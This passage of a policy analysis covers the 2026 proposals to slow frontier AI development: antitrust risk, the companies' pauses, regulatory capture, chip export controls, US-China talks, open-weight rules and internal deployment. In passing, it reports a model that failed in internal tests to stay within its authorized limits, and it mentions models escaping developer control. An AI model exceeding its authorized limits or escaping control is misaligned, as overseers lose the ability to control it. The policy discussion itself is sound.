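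*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, objects that Amodei has a large financial interest in the rules he recommends. That is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't show that they are false. Some critics of the July statement asked why an industry that wanted to slow down needed the federal government's help. The developers' best answer is that a company slowing down alone loses ground to the others. This explains why they want a law, but it doesn't excuse them from taking the precautions they can manage on their own.

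### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to arrange a slowdown among themselves. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

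Amodei foresaw the problem and proposed in September that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Officials would not have to take part in those conversations.

Six days after that essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow their development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They allege that the companies largely reached this agreement on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed it. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers throughout the country, but the court had not certified such a class by October 3, according to *Anthropic,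 OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

The plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that their complaint relies on public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The companies could reply that they endorsed an idea and then made their own decisions. Google's behavior would support that defense, since Freedom Bunker counts four new frontier models from the company between mid-October and November 18.

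If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, a 1978 Supreme Court decision may help them. A professional society of engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the law does not allow the defense that competition itself is dangerous. The subscribers' lawyers make the same point about AI, writing that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

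Another line of Supreme Court decisions, beginning in 1961, protects companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would harm their competitors. The leading developers can therefore lobby together for a mandatory wait. If Congress passed one, each company could slow down to comply with the law, without an agreement with the others. Amodei's November plan for legislation therefore carries much less legal risk than OpenAI's plan for an agreement among developers.

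The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares some of the developers' fears. He told CBS News that AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies controlled its safety through private agreements. People who worry about monopoly have further reasons to oppose an antitrust exemption. Companies discussing when it is safe to train a model could reveal their plans to each other, which would help them restrict competition. Customers and smaller rivals would not take part in these discussions, and an exemption might prevent them from suing.

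Supporters of cooperation worry that the present uncertainty prevents useful work. Another article in Lawfare recommends legal protection for responsible cooperation on safety. Until Congress acts, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

Such guidance would probably help two companies share a method for detecting dangerous behavior, because sharing it does not limit what either can sell. The guidance would be less useful for a joint pause. *Lawfare*'s article on pauses describes them as the hardest case, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also treats restrictions on output as an antitrust concern. A narrow exemption could let companies share safety research and evidence of danger, but not prices or release dates, and leave the length of any pause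 to the government.

### What have the companies given up?

Slowing down while rivals do not is better evidence of a company's sincerity than only asking for a law. Both Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2026.

Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees into safety-related work and was moving more than 100 others. Freedom Bunker adds that the company suspended general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

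Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios. In September, OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Diario TI. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

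These delays put the companies at some disadvantage. Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google kept releasing models in the meantime. But Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, so its next model may arrive less than six weeks late.

The companies also had selfish reasons to wait. Few businesses would want to sell an agent that ignores its owner's limits, and OpenAI had reason to fear lawsuits and government investigations after the attack. Anthropic said no security incident had caused its delay, but better protection for its model's parameters also protects the company's most valuable property. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes this kind of training as the most expensive stage of building a model, so postponing it also postpones a large expense.

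UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, the largest such sale in history. With that much money, the company can easily afford a short delay. Amodei announced the postponement 11 days after the listing, too late to affect what investors paid in the sale unless they had already heard about it.

The listing could make future delays harder for Anthropic, because shareholders may object if Google's models overtake its own. It also gives Anthropic a stronger commercial reason to want a law that slows Google down too. Anthropic's support for such a law therefore doesn't show that it would accept the same delay alone.

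The evidence is more consistent with mixed motives than with fear or self-interest alone. Commercial motives will become a less convincing explanation if Anthropic's safeguards are not ready in January and it extends the delay while Google keeps gaining customers. They will become more convincing if Anthropic drops its voluntary measures but still demands that its competitors adopt them.

### Would a shared slowdown be regulatory capture?

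Under Stigler's approach, the 60- to 90-day wait looks suspicious because the industry asked for it, and the leading companies might spend less on training while earning more from existing models. If their profits rose, Stigler would probably conclude that the rule's real purpose was to raise profits, even if it also prevented some accidents.

The public-interest definition requires more. The companies' essays and lobbying clearly meet its condition that the industry act on purpose, although a law would also need other supporters. It is harder to decide whether the wait would harm the public.

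That would be partly testable. If evaluators regularly found dangerous behavior in the second and third months of the wait, and developers fixed it before using the model to build another, the public would have good reason to accept the delay. If evaluators found nothing after the first two weeks for several generations of models, a 90-day wait would look excessive. If the companies then lobbied to keep it while raising prices and cutting research, the case that this was regulatory capture would be strong.

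A law that imposes a useful delay could still contain clauses that result from regulatory capture. Congress might require 90 days of testing but exempt a model that one influential company was about to finish. An antitrust waiver might let companies discuss release dates when safety required them to discuss only dangerous behavior. Each clause would need to be judged separately against the public interest.

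### What was law by December 2026?

At the start of December 2026, Amodei was still describing his plan as an outline for possible legislation. None of the state or European laws described earlier requires a regular wait between generations of models. The planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would require disclosures and audits but no wait, and the White House accord is voluntary. Anthropic's 14-day rule and January training date applied only to Anthropic, which could change either without asking a regulator.

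## Would foreign rivals and open models cancel a slowdown?

A US law that slowed American developers would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies whose best models trail the leading American ones by several months. If these companies kept improving their models at the same speed, they would eventually catch up, and the world's best AI would again advance as fast as before. The law would still delay AI, but by no more than the Americans' original lead.

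### How long the lead would last

Suppose the American developers are *L* months ahead, meaning their rival needs *L* months to reach their current level. A law then cuts the Americans' speed to a fraction *s* of what it was, while the rival advances at the Americans' former speed. After *t* months, the rival has made *t* months of progress at that former speed, and the Americans have made *s* × *t* months of progress. The rival catches up when *t* = *L* + *s* × *t*, or *t* = *L*/(1 − *s*).

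If the Americans have a four-month lead and slow to half speed, a rival that continues at the old speed catches up in 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 months. The Americans make four months' worth of progress in that time, so the best AI in the world is four months behind where it would have been without the slowdown. The rival then takes the lead and continues at that speed, so the delay stays at four months.

A stricter law would not make the delay any longer. While the Americans still lead, the delay is (1 − *s*) × *t* months. The rival catches up when *t* = *L*/(1 − *s*), so the delay at that point is *L* for any value of *s*.

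| Speed of the American developers | Rival draws level (4-month lead) | Rival draws level (8-month lead) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of former speed | after 40 months | after 80 months |
| 73% | after about 15 months | after about 30 months |
| 50% | after 8 months | after 16 months |
| Full stop | after 4 months | after 8 months |
| Longest possible delay to the world's best AI | 4 months | 8 months |

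The 73 percent row is roughly what Amodei's proposed 90-day wait would do if each new model made research four times as fast.

If the Americans slowed to half speed, a rival four months behind would not change when a capability that is already close first arrived. The Americans would reach a capability three months away in month 6, and the rival could not reach it until month 7. But the rival would be first to a capability twelve months away, reaching it in month 16, while the Americans would take until month 24.

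Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities. An American law alone could not provide that much time if an unaffected rival were only four or eight months behind.

### How far behind are the rivals?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters are private. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) made the same comparison using a different index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate published in September by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

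| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best publicly released US models | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and the first closed model to match its score | 3.4 months |
| Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models and leading closed US models | just over 4 months |

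The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public, and it found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Developers can pick public tests that suit their models, or train for them. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice what public tests show. Doubling Epoch's four months would give CAISI's eight, but this may be a coincidence because Epoch's index includes some private tests.

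These gaps also measure how long ago the leading model reached the trailing model's current score, whereas *L* in the formula is how long the trailing developer will need to reach the leader's current score. yaroslavvb points out that GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, when the best closed model already scored 60. GLM's developer could need more than 3.4 months to gain those nine points. Epoch's average gap was 8 points on its index. At the recent rate of 14 to 15 points a year, closing it would take between six and seven months, not four.

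The comparison between open and closed models only partly matches the one between China and the United States. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some of theirs. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in late 2026, so their real lead may have been longer than the one measured from released models.

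The gap also varies by task. At its release in July, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other user interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found it far behind on offensive cyber tasks. CAISI based its estimate of K3's cyber ability on only 41 tasks from one benchmark, so the size of that gap is very uncertain. Still, Axios' headline was premature. Four to eight months is a reasonable range for *L*, perhaps less in some kinds of programming and more in cyber.

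### Would the rivals keep their speed?

If the rival advances at a fraction *r* of the Americans' former speed, it catches up after *L*/(*r* − *s*) months, or never if *r* is no greater than *s*. For example, if the Americans have a four-month lead and slow to half speed while the rival advances at 80 percent, the rival catches up in about 13 months (4 ÷ 0.3). By then, the world's best AI is nearly seven months behind where it would have been without the slowdown. The delay keeps growing after that, because the rival is also slower than the Americans were before the slowdown.

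If leading developers slowed down, a rival might slow down too because it would have less to copy. Developers can learn from their competitors' papers and train a model on a better model's answers, which is called *distillation*. The Decoder's article suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks. That would make sense if American companies block many cyber requests, leaving fewer such answers to learn from. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology.

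A company that only copied the leaders would slow down as much as they did and never overtake them. But we cannot tell from the size of the gap how much Chinese developers depend on copying, because a developer could stay the same number of months behind either by copying each new model or by working independently at the leaders' speed.

The American companies' pauses in late 2026 could provide better evidence. If Chinese models catch up by about as many weeks as OpenAI and Anthropic lost, their developers probably don't depend much on copying American models. If the gap stays the same, copying is a more likely explanation. But Google kept releasing models, so a company that depended on copying could have copied Google's.

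A law that delayed only releases could even widen the gap. American researchers would keep using their newest models internally, while foreign developers would have to wait to see those models' answers.

Rivals also need chips. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much AI computing power as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. The gaps that CAISI and Epoch measured in 2026 are shorter. Copying may have made up for some of the missing chips, or computing power may matter less than Alexander thought.

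Investors, however, could help a rival speed up. CAISI (2026) notes that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. An American slowdown might bring such companies more money, but export controls limit the chips they can buy with it.

Unlike foreign developers, open-weight models could sustain some progress even if every government banned new training, because people could adapt the models they had already downloaded and use them for research. But users with few chips could not restore the old pace, which would require training better models from scratch. Published parameters also let new developers start months rather than years behind the frontier, which could increase the number of close rivals over time.

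### Chip exports and Nvidia's lobbying

Export controls limit which chips American companies may sell to China, so lobbying over these controls can change how fast China advances relative to the United States. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the United States would add 10 times as much, and if the government also allowed the chip sales under discussion in 2025, it would add about twice as much.

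Unlike frontier developers, Nvidia has an interest in selling advanced AI chips abroad. It makes most of these chips and earns money from developers in any country that can buy them, whether or not American companies stay ahead. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies.

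By May the buyers had not received any of these chips, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. Nvidia won the rule it wanted, but there is no sign yet that this sped up Chinese AI. The projected ratio of 2 probably overstates the effect H200 sales could have. Alexander described the chip under discussion in 2025 as the best value on the market, whereas the H200 is a second-tier chip.

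Supporters of chip exports argue that sales keep China dependent on American chips and give it less reason to make its own. Alexander replies that China wants its own chip industry regardless and would use American chips while building it. The low number of orders fits his reply better. He also argues that every chip sold to China is one that American developers cannot use. If chips are scarce, exports could slightly slow frontier AI development in America and help China catch up.

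The politics turned against Nvidia in the autumn. The New York Times reported in late October that US intelligence officials believed a woman close to Huang was working for Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and major Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security, and China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Huang resigned on November 12, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied its members.

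On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centers. A week later it restricted exports to Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies. Members of both parties in Congress wanted to go further by adding chip controls to the annual defense bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. House leaders of both parties supported adding some restrictions, but Congress had not passed them by the start of December. Meanwhile, Nvidia was looking for lobbyists with Democratic connections.

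Some AI developers are lobbying against Nvidia's position. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI now supports tighter chip limits, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have warned officials about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, argues in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American companies would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as serious competition. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety".

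Officials could loosen controls on chip exports to China for Nvidia's benefit or tighten them for OpenAI's. Either decision could be regulatory capture if it harmed the public, but they would have opposite effects on how long an American slowdown lasted. Looser controls would help China catch up sooner, while tighter ones would preserve more of the American lead and might make American companies more willing to accept a law that slowed them.

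### Would regulation hand China the lead?

Officials and companies have cited competition with China to argue against AI rules in general. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". David Sacks, the former White House adviser who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, has also made this argument. Alexander finds his position inconsistent, because Sacks also worked to loosen US controls on chip exports to China.

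Alexander's main reply is that the rules would cost AI companies little. He counts the disclosure duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, plus testing models for dangerous abilities. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run such tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and he supposes that a large company would have to spend $25 million. That is about 0.1 percent of the $25 billion or more that training GPT-6 might cost. People who work at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay could raise this to 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for future rules that might require outside audits and checks on where chips are. With the total at 2 percent, an American model that would have used ten times as much computing power as China's best would use about 9.8 times as much.

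If ten times as much computing power is worth one to two years, and each equal percentage increase is worth the same amount of time, then a 2 percent cost means a delay of about three to six days. Alexander allows that he could be wrong by a factor of ten. A 20 percent cost would mean a delay of one to two months, which is a quarter to half of a four-month lead.

His estimate for the future rules looks low. Checking the location of chips would require chipmakers, exporters and data centers to make changes, and he admits he doesn't know the details. But he is right about the disclosure laws, which cost so little that they could hardly determine which country leads.

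The reply does not work for a law designed to slow development. A company can pay for extra tests, but money cannot shorten a mandatory 90-day wait. A cap on training compute would also hold companies back more each year, because they would own more chips that they could not use for larger training runs. Alexander mostly avoids this problem by pointing out that most advocates of a pause want China to pause too. For an American slowdown without China, the catch-up formula is a better guide than his 2 percent.

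He also argues that safety rules might strengthen the American position. SB 53 makes developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, which might lead them to guard those models better against Chinese spies. Devices that report a chip's location would make chips harder to smuggle. A catastrophe could bring much harsher rules, so modest rules that prevented one might save time overall. These effects are plausible, but he doesn't measure them.

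Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. He argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety rules to extend a lead that disappears so quickly. He also claims that well-designed rules often help innovation, but he relies largely on research about environmental regulation, which may not apply to AI.

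Alexander's argument is strongest if the American lead is large, and Abiri's is strongest if it is short-lived. The gaps measured in 2026 fit Abiri's description better. Even a short lead may still be worth protecting, because a few months could matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself very quickly. But a short lead also means that China could soon cancel out a slowdown that applied only to American companies. This is a good reason to seek a joint limit, though a weak argument against rules that would delay a developer by a few days.

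### What have the United States and China agreed?

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, but not to slow it down. In May 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue. At their September meeting in Washington, they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. Bessent said the two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

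Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's official news agency quoted Xi as saying, more generally, that he wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

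A limit on AI development looks unlikely under the current US administration. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September meeting may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

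Even the incident channel is unfinished. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and assign technical staff to the work. In mid-November, it was still unclear from public statements who would run the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

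### What would a joint limit need?

Each country would need to detect cheating before the other gained too much from it. Suppose both are level and agree to develop AI at half speed. If one secretly returns to full speed, it gains half a month of progress on the other every month. By the time inspectors noticed six months later, it would be three months ahead. Under an agreement to stop completely, it would be six months ahead. A milder limit therefore leaves more time to detect violations, although it slows AI less.

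The governments would have to limit something that inspectors can measure. Training compute is the obvious choice, because it requires large numbers of chips in data centers that are hard to hide. Alexander considers location tags on chips a key technology for monitoring an international pause. Nvidia has begun to require some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are, though it does this to enforce export controls. Tags on new American chips would not reveal chips already smuggled into China or those that Chinese companies make. China would have to declare those chips and let inspectors check.

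Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were being used for, since the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. They could examine records of large computing jobs, but both governments would worry that this would expose commercial and military secrets.

A fixed compute limit would weaken as researchers found ways to train better models with less computing power. The two countries could lower the limit over time or test the models directly. Direct tests would require access to unreleased models, and a developer might hide its best one. The limit would also have to cover companies in other countries, unless they were too far behind to catch up while it was in force.

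## Can capture change who builds AI and where it is used?

Industry influence can probably change who builds AI and where people use it more easily than it can change the pace of development. A state can keep chatbots out of therapy whatever Chinese developers do, but a law that slows only American developers loses its effect once a rival catches up. There is fairly good evidence that industry influence has already affected the choice of which harms to regulate, but only weak evidence that captured rules will drive out open-weight models.

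### Rules that open-weight developers cannot meet

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and such a model is also harder to keep safe. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball lists safeguards that frontier developers might provide, then concedes in a footnote that open-weight developers often cannot monitor use. They also cannot guarantee several other safeguards, because anyone with the parameters can remove those safeguards, often with very little computing power.

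A law could shut out open-weight models without mentioning them. If developers were liable for whatever people did with modified copies, they could be sued for as long as those copies existed. Open-weight developers could not meet a license condition that required them to withdraw a dangerous model on demand. Auditors testing a published model's safeguards would have to assume that some users had already removed them.

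Even a test that applies equally to everyone can have this effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule forbids the release of any model that helps with more than 1 percent of requests for advice on weapons. Without filters, a model helps with 40 percent of them, and its filters block 99 percent of those answers. The model passes with 0.4 percent if it is offered as a service, but fails with 40 percent if it is offered as a download, because users can remove the filters.

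The safety case for such a rule is that open models are more dangerous than closed ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says it has never called for a blanket ban on open weights. According to the trade publication Forkast, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on how limited the present safeguards for open models are.

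Forkast also accuses Amodei of asking the state to protect his company's intellectual property "under the guise of safety", and says that only a few firms could afford the safeguards he wants. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that without open models, the remaining developers could charge customers more. Any company with servers can host an open-weight model, so the hosts compete and push the price toward the cost of the computing.

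More than 270 organizations had signed a letter against premature limits on open weights by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Microsoft hosts the letter and rents out servers on which customers run open models, so there are commercial interests on both sides of this dispute.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because both depend on how much a published model adds to what a malicious person could already do. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed this added risk, but that this might change with the next generation. If he is right, a strict rule adopted too early would harm the public, and would be capture if closed developers had lobbied for it, although the same rule could be justified a year later.

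So far, industry influence has protected open models at least as often as it has threatened them. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, report that Google asked the European Union in 2021 to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, and that the final Act exempts many open-source systems. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, sought similar exceptions throughout California's SB 1047. Yew and Judge add that companies can exploit the vagueness of the term "open-source". Meta applied it to its Llama models although others disputed the label, and a developer whose label is accepted may escape some duties without being very open.

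Regulation is also probably not what keeps American models closed. The Manhattan Institute says the leading developers do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear that competitors will train on the results. These companies already want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The institute proposes that, in return, they be required to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the risks.

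Governments may also restrict open weights for their own reasons. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft Chinese rules whose thresholds include 10²⁶ operations of training compute, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models. Foreigners could still use some Chinese AI services online, but a developer might need approval to let them download a model above the thresholds. Strict Chinese controls could remove more open-weight models from the American market than any American company has managed to.

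### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that delays only a model's release lets the company keep using the model to build the next one. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and Pistillo (2025) expect the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that build them.

Delaying a release could speed up research. Suppose a company would move a fifth of its research chips to serving customers at launch. If a rule postpones the launch by 90 days, researchers have 25 percent more computing power during that time than if the launch had gone ahead. On Gan's assumption that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, they work about 12 percent faster, and the next model arrives about 11 days sooner. The gain disappears if the lost sales force the company to cut its research budget.

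Models that companies use internally may also be riskier than the ones they release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that developers often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change company code or start training runs, which an ordinary chatbot cannot do. Outsiders are unlikely to notice a problem, because no customers use the model and no independent researchers test it.

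Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules treated internal use as of January 2026. The last row of the table comes from *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts.

| Law or proposal | What it does about internal use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably applies once a company puts a model to work in its own operations | No detailed report on a model until it goes on the market |
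| California's SB 53 | Large developers send the state confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Summaries only, with no independent check |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same summaries, and large developers must register with the state | Registration identifies the developer but not its internal models |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill | Officials can demand code, training data and parameters | Its ban covers only models that leave the company |
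| Anthropic's draft federal bill | A judge could halt a model's use as well as its release | Covers only a few severe, near-term risks |

The two state laws also require developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A company could give a few researchers access, add more each week and never reach an obvious moment of deployment. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March the model may be much more capable, even though the company considered each change too small to report.

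The 2025 Senate bill lets officials demand information from any covered developer, but they need information to find out who is covered. If a company never releases its model, officials may not know there is anything to ask about.

Kwon and Casper trace the gap to assumptions that lawmakers borrowed from product regulation, where the danger begins when somebody buys the product. Lawmakers could have made that mistake without any capture or lobbying. Capture is more likely to enter later, through terms that developers define for themselves. For example, a company that decides which changes are "material" can weaken its own duties without asking legislators for anything.

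Amodei's November plan would also cover internal use. If Congress passed it, the gap would be much smaller.

No company is known to have kept its best model internal for long because of a release rule. A company that holds a model back loses sales when a rival can sell a similar one a few months later. That could change if using the model internally speeds up research enough to outweigh the lost sales. Release rules would then encourage secrecy when internal use had the most effect on the pace of AI development.

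Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to close the gap. A law could cover any model that does important work for the company or has access to sensitive systems, but regulators would have to rely on the company's account of what the model does. A law could instead cover any model that has used a set amount of computing power after training. Regulators could check this more easily, but the threshold might cover a harmless model that summarizes documents all day and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

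### Which harms get regulated?

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, by which he means powerful organizations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. He also criticizes several proposals for reducing the problem. Because he is warning about rules that legislatures might write, his article is better evidence that capture could happen than that it already has.

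The R Street Institute gives a similar warning, using the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists". The economist Bruce Yandle named the theory after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were closed. R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists, arguing that their sincere concerns give incumbents respectable cover.

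The theory explains how a bad rule can win support, but not how to tell whether a rule is bad. Baptists may be right about alcohol even if bootleggers profit from restrictions on its sale. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued during the 2023 dispute over open models that not every safety rule is regulatory capture and that challengers were asking for government action too.

Yew and Judge worry about the opposite outcome, in which companies use safety work to avoid binding rules. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing one. A company might avoid privacy law by training on artificial data that describes no real person. It might try to change future law by publishing its own safety tests and persuading legislators to rely on them.

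Their best example is that developers call their evaluations rigorous when they present voluntary safety policies, but when legislators propose binding rules, OpenAI and Anthropic have called the science of evaluation "nascent". Anthropic gave this as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. Governments and universities then help develop the science, often with the companies' money, and their involvement makes the voluntary system look more trustworthy. Yew and Judge compare this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which depended on fees from the banks whose bonds they rated.

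The two claims about evaluations are less inconsistent than they sound. A test can be good enough for a company that can replace it next month but still too immature to write into a statute. Anthropic also began asking for mandatory tests in 2026, which would be odd if its safety work had only been a way to avoid them. Yew and Judge claim only that these safety techniques can also serve the companies' legal interests, not that the techniques fail to protect people.

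The fight over SB 1047 supports part of their argument. The industry apparently preferred voluntary safety work to safety law. The AI Now Institute contrasts the industry's resistance to the bill with the US government's work on AI safety, in which officials had deferred to industry expertise.

A focus on catastrophes can also leave people less protected from other harms. Some experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared rules that favor some policy goals too heavily over others. Anthropic's draft bill shows how narrow a safety law could be. According to Baker Botts, the government could halt a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, so software that wrongly rejected a million job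 applicants would not qualify.

That limit matters less if other laws deal with job applicants. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would override state law only on specific matters related to catastrophic risk, such as testing, and would leave states free to regulate everything else. A broader override would remove protections unrelated to catastrophe. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Few voters will ever read the detailed wording of such a clause, but it could decide which harms remain regulated.

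The EU has already treated the two kinds of harm differently, by postponing its rules on AI in hiring and medical devices but not those on frontier models. Companies also wanted lighter rules for frontier models, so their influence cannot fully explain the difference.

People who support focusing on catastrophe reply that the worst harms deserve the most attention. A 1 percent chance of an attack that kills a million people is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, which would justify a lot of regulation. If the chance is 0.001 percent, the expected loss is 10 lives, and faulty medical software might easily be worse. Nobody knows which figure is closer. The companies have some of the best information about the risk, which gives them influence over which harms regulators focus on, whether or not they abuse it.

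The reply is still a good one, because a legislature can require both tests for biological weapons and fair hiring, in separate laws. The risk is a bargain in which companies accept the first law in exchange for the repeal of the second.

Such a bargain might slow AI development slightly by shifting attention toward catastrophic risk, even as it helped companies that sell hiring software. Laws on catastrophic risk apply to frontier developers and could delay their models, whereas laws on hiring mostly burden the businesses that use AI for hiring.

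### Doctors, lawyers and drivers

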